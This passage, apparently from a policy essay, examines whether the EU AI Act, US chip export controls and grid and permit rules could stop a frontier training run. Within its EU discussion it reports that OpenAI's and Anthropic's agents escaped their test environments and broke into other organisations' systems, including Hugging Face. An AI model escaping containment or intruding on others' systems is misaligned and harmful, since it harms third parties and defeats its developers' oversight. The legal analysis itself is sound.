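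Recital 97 says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. This suggests that the duties may apply to other internal uses, as the Commission concludes in its guidelines. For example, if a company used an unreleased model to check every message sent to a chatbot it sells in France, the Commission could say that the company had placed the unreleased model on the market too. The company would reply that a recital can help to interpret the Act but cannot replace its definition of placing on the market, which requires supply.

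Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, has examined in most detail whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope, that would cover it, and tests them against the research exemptions. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts a model because it stays in-house. She notes that AI companies increasingly use their own models for AI research, so some of the most consequential uses may never involve a customer.

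The Texas company has the stronger argument as long as it is only training the model. Its argument would be weaker if it had started from a base model it already sells in the EU. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one pretraining run as the same model, so further training in Texas would be part of the life cycle of a product already on the European market. The Commission could then demand information about the run. After an evaluation that raised serious concern, it could also request measures to reduce the risk, and it might try to include a pause in training. But no provision mentions stopping a run, and the powers to restrict, withdraw and recall all concern the market. If the company refused, the Commission could try to fine it but could not send anyone to Texas to stop the run.

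### Did the Act cover the summer's incidents?

The dispute over unreleased models became practical when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped their tests and entered other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, described an EU inquiry into both companies and discussed whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which summarises that report, legal experts thought the Act did not apply because it generally excludes testing before a model's launch, but a Commission official disagreed.

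According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (in Italian), the official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, take the opposite view. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* they say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that the Commission can enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. He gave cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse as examples.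 His wording sounds broader than the official's, but on both accounts the Commission needs an effect in the EU before it can act.

The Act's text favours the critics where a model has never been on sale. The Act applies when a company supplies a model to the market, and a model's attack on another company's servers does not count as supply, even though it harms the market. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face.

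The Commission can reply that Article 2(8) protects testing, and that breaking into another company's computers is no longer testing. Similarly, a car maker's freedom to test brakes on a private track doesn't extend to a car that crashes through the fence. This is a reason for a law to cover escapes, but it doesn't show that this law does. Even if the testing exclusion no longer applied, the company would still not have placed the unreleased model on the market.

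The Commission has a stronger case with models that Europeans can already buy. Testing a model after its launch does not happen "prior to" its being placed on the market, so the exclusion no longer applies. The life-cycle argument might also cover an unreleased model built on the same pretraining run as a released one. This could matter for Hugging Face, because OpenAI, as quoted by Andrš, found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If that model shared a base with one OpenAI was selling in Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI was already the internal model's provider.

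Maarten Herbosch argued in the legal publication Lawfare in October that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). That is weak evidence that the Act required them to, since a company may brief a regulator just to stay on good terms with it.

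A fine over the July break-in would also be difficult because the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, and EU law does not allow a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place. The Commission would be safer relying on later conduct, such as an incomplete answer to its questions.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI incidents on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step. No finding of a breach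 has become public.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power will cover only models that have already escaped. The Texas run has harmed nobody in Europe, so neither Regnier's version nor the official's would let the Commission act against it.

### Chips

A training run needs a large number of advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. These controls apply when a chip leaves the country or when someone abroad transfers it. A company in Texas can buy any number of chips without approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), however dangerous the model it plans to train.

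BIS's November rule extends the licence requirement to chips for data centres abroad that will serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Before the rule, a Chinese developer that could not buy the chips could often rent them abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, planning to train a model there on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Under the rule, the company supplying such servers may need a licence before it ships them.

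This gives BIS more influence over a Chinese company's future runs in Malaysia than over an American company's runs in Texas. But its influence is greatest before delivery, because a new refusal does not remove servers that were already lawfully shipped to Kuala Lumpur. BIS could warn the servers' owner that it would get no more chips unless it dropped its Chinese customer. If the owner wanted the next generation of chips, it might agree, and the run would then stop because of a commercial decision made under pressure. If it already had all the chips it needed, it could wait until the run was over.

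Officials also cannot switch off a chip after it has been sold. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contained no remote kill switch, and argued against adding one because hackers might learn to use it. To stop chips that are already running, a government must get the owner's cooperation or cut off the electricity.

Withholding chips can still have a large effect over a longer period. A developer that wants to train a model ten times larger usually needs a new data centre with new hardware, and being refused a licence may delay the developer by a year or force it to use less efficient chips. The developer may also look for a country where the rules don't apply. The controls therefore mainly affect who can train the next generation of models, and where.

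### Electricity and data-centre approvals

The largest training runs use as much electricity as a city, so a developer often has to wait for a new connection to the grid. In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centres waiting to connect. Such a pause can hold up a project that already has land, money and chips, and nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous. It doesn't affect data centres that are already connected, so the company in the hypothetical would keep training while its competitors waited for a connection.

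Developers also have ways around the queue. They can build in another state, rent space in a data centre that already has power, or generate electricity themselves. The AI company xAI brought in gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, and was using some of them in 2024, months before the local health department gave it a permit. A regulator that proves a breach of air-pollution law can sometimes get a court to shut down the generators, but the company could restart the training run as soon as it had a permit or a cleaner turbine.

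Approvals for buildings, water and electricity lines have the same limitation. If an official who disliked a model refused a grid connection and cited lack of capacity, the developer could challenge the refusal as a pretext and would probably win if the grid had room. If the shortage was real, the refusal would be lawful, but it would apply equally to data centres that train frontier models and those that only store files.

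Texas can also cut electricity to some data centres that are already running. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires large new electricity users, generally those of 75 megawatts or more, to be ready to reduce their consumption when the grid is close to failing. A cut would interrupt a training run within minutes, unless the data centre had enough backup power. However, the grid operator can order cuts only to prevent blackouts, not because a model is dangerous. Once the emergency ended, the data centre would get its electricity back, and the company could resume training from its last saved checkpoint.
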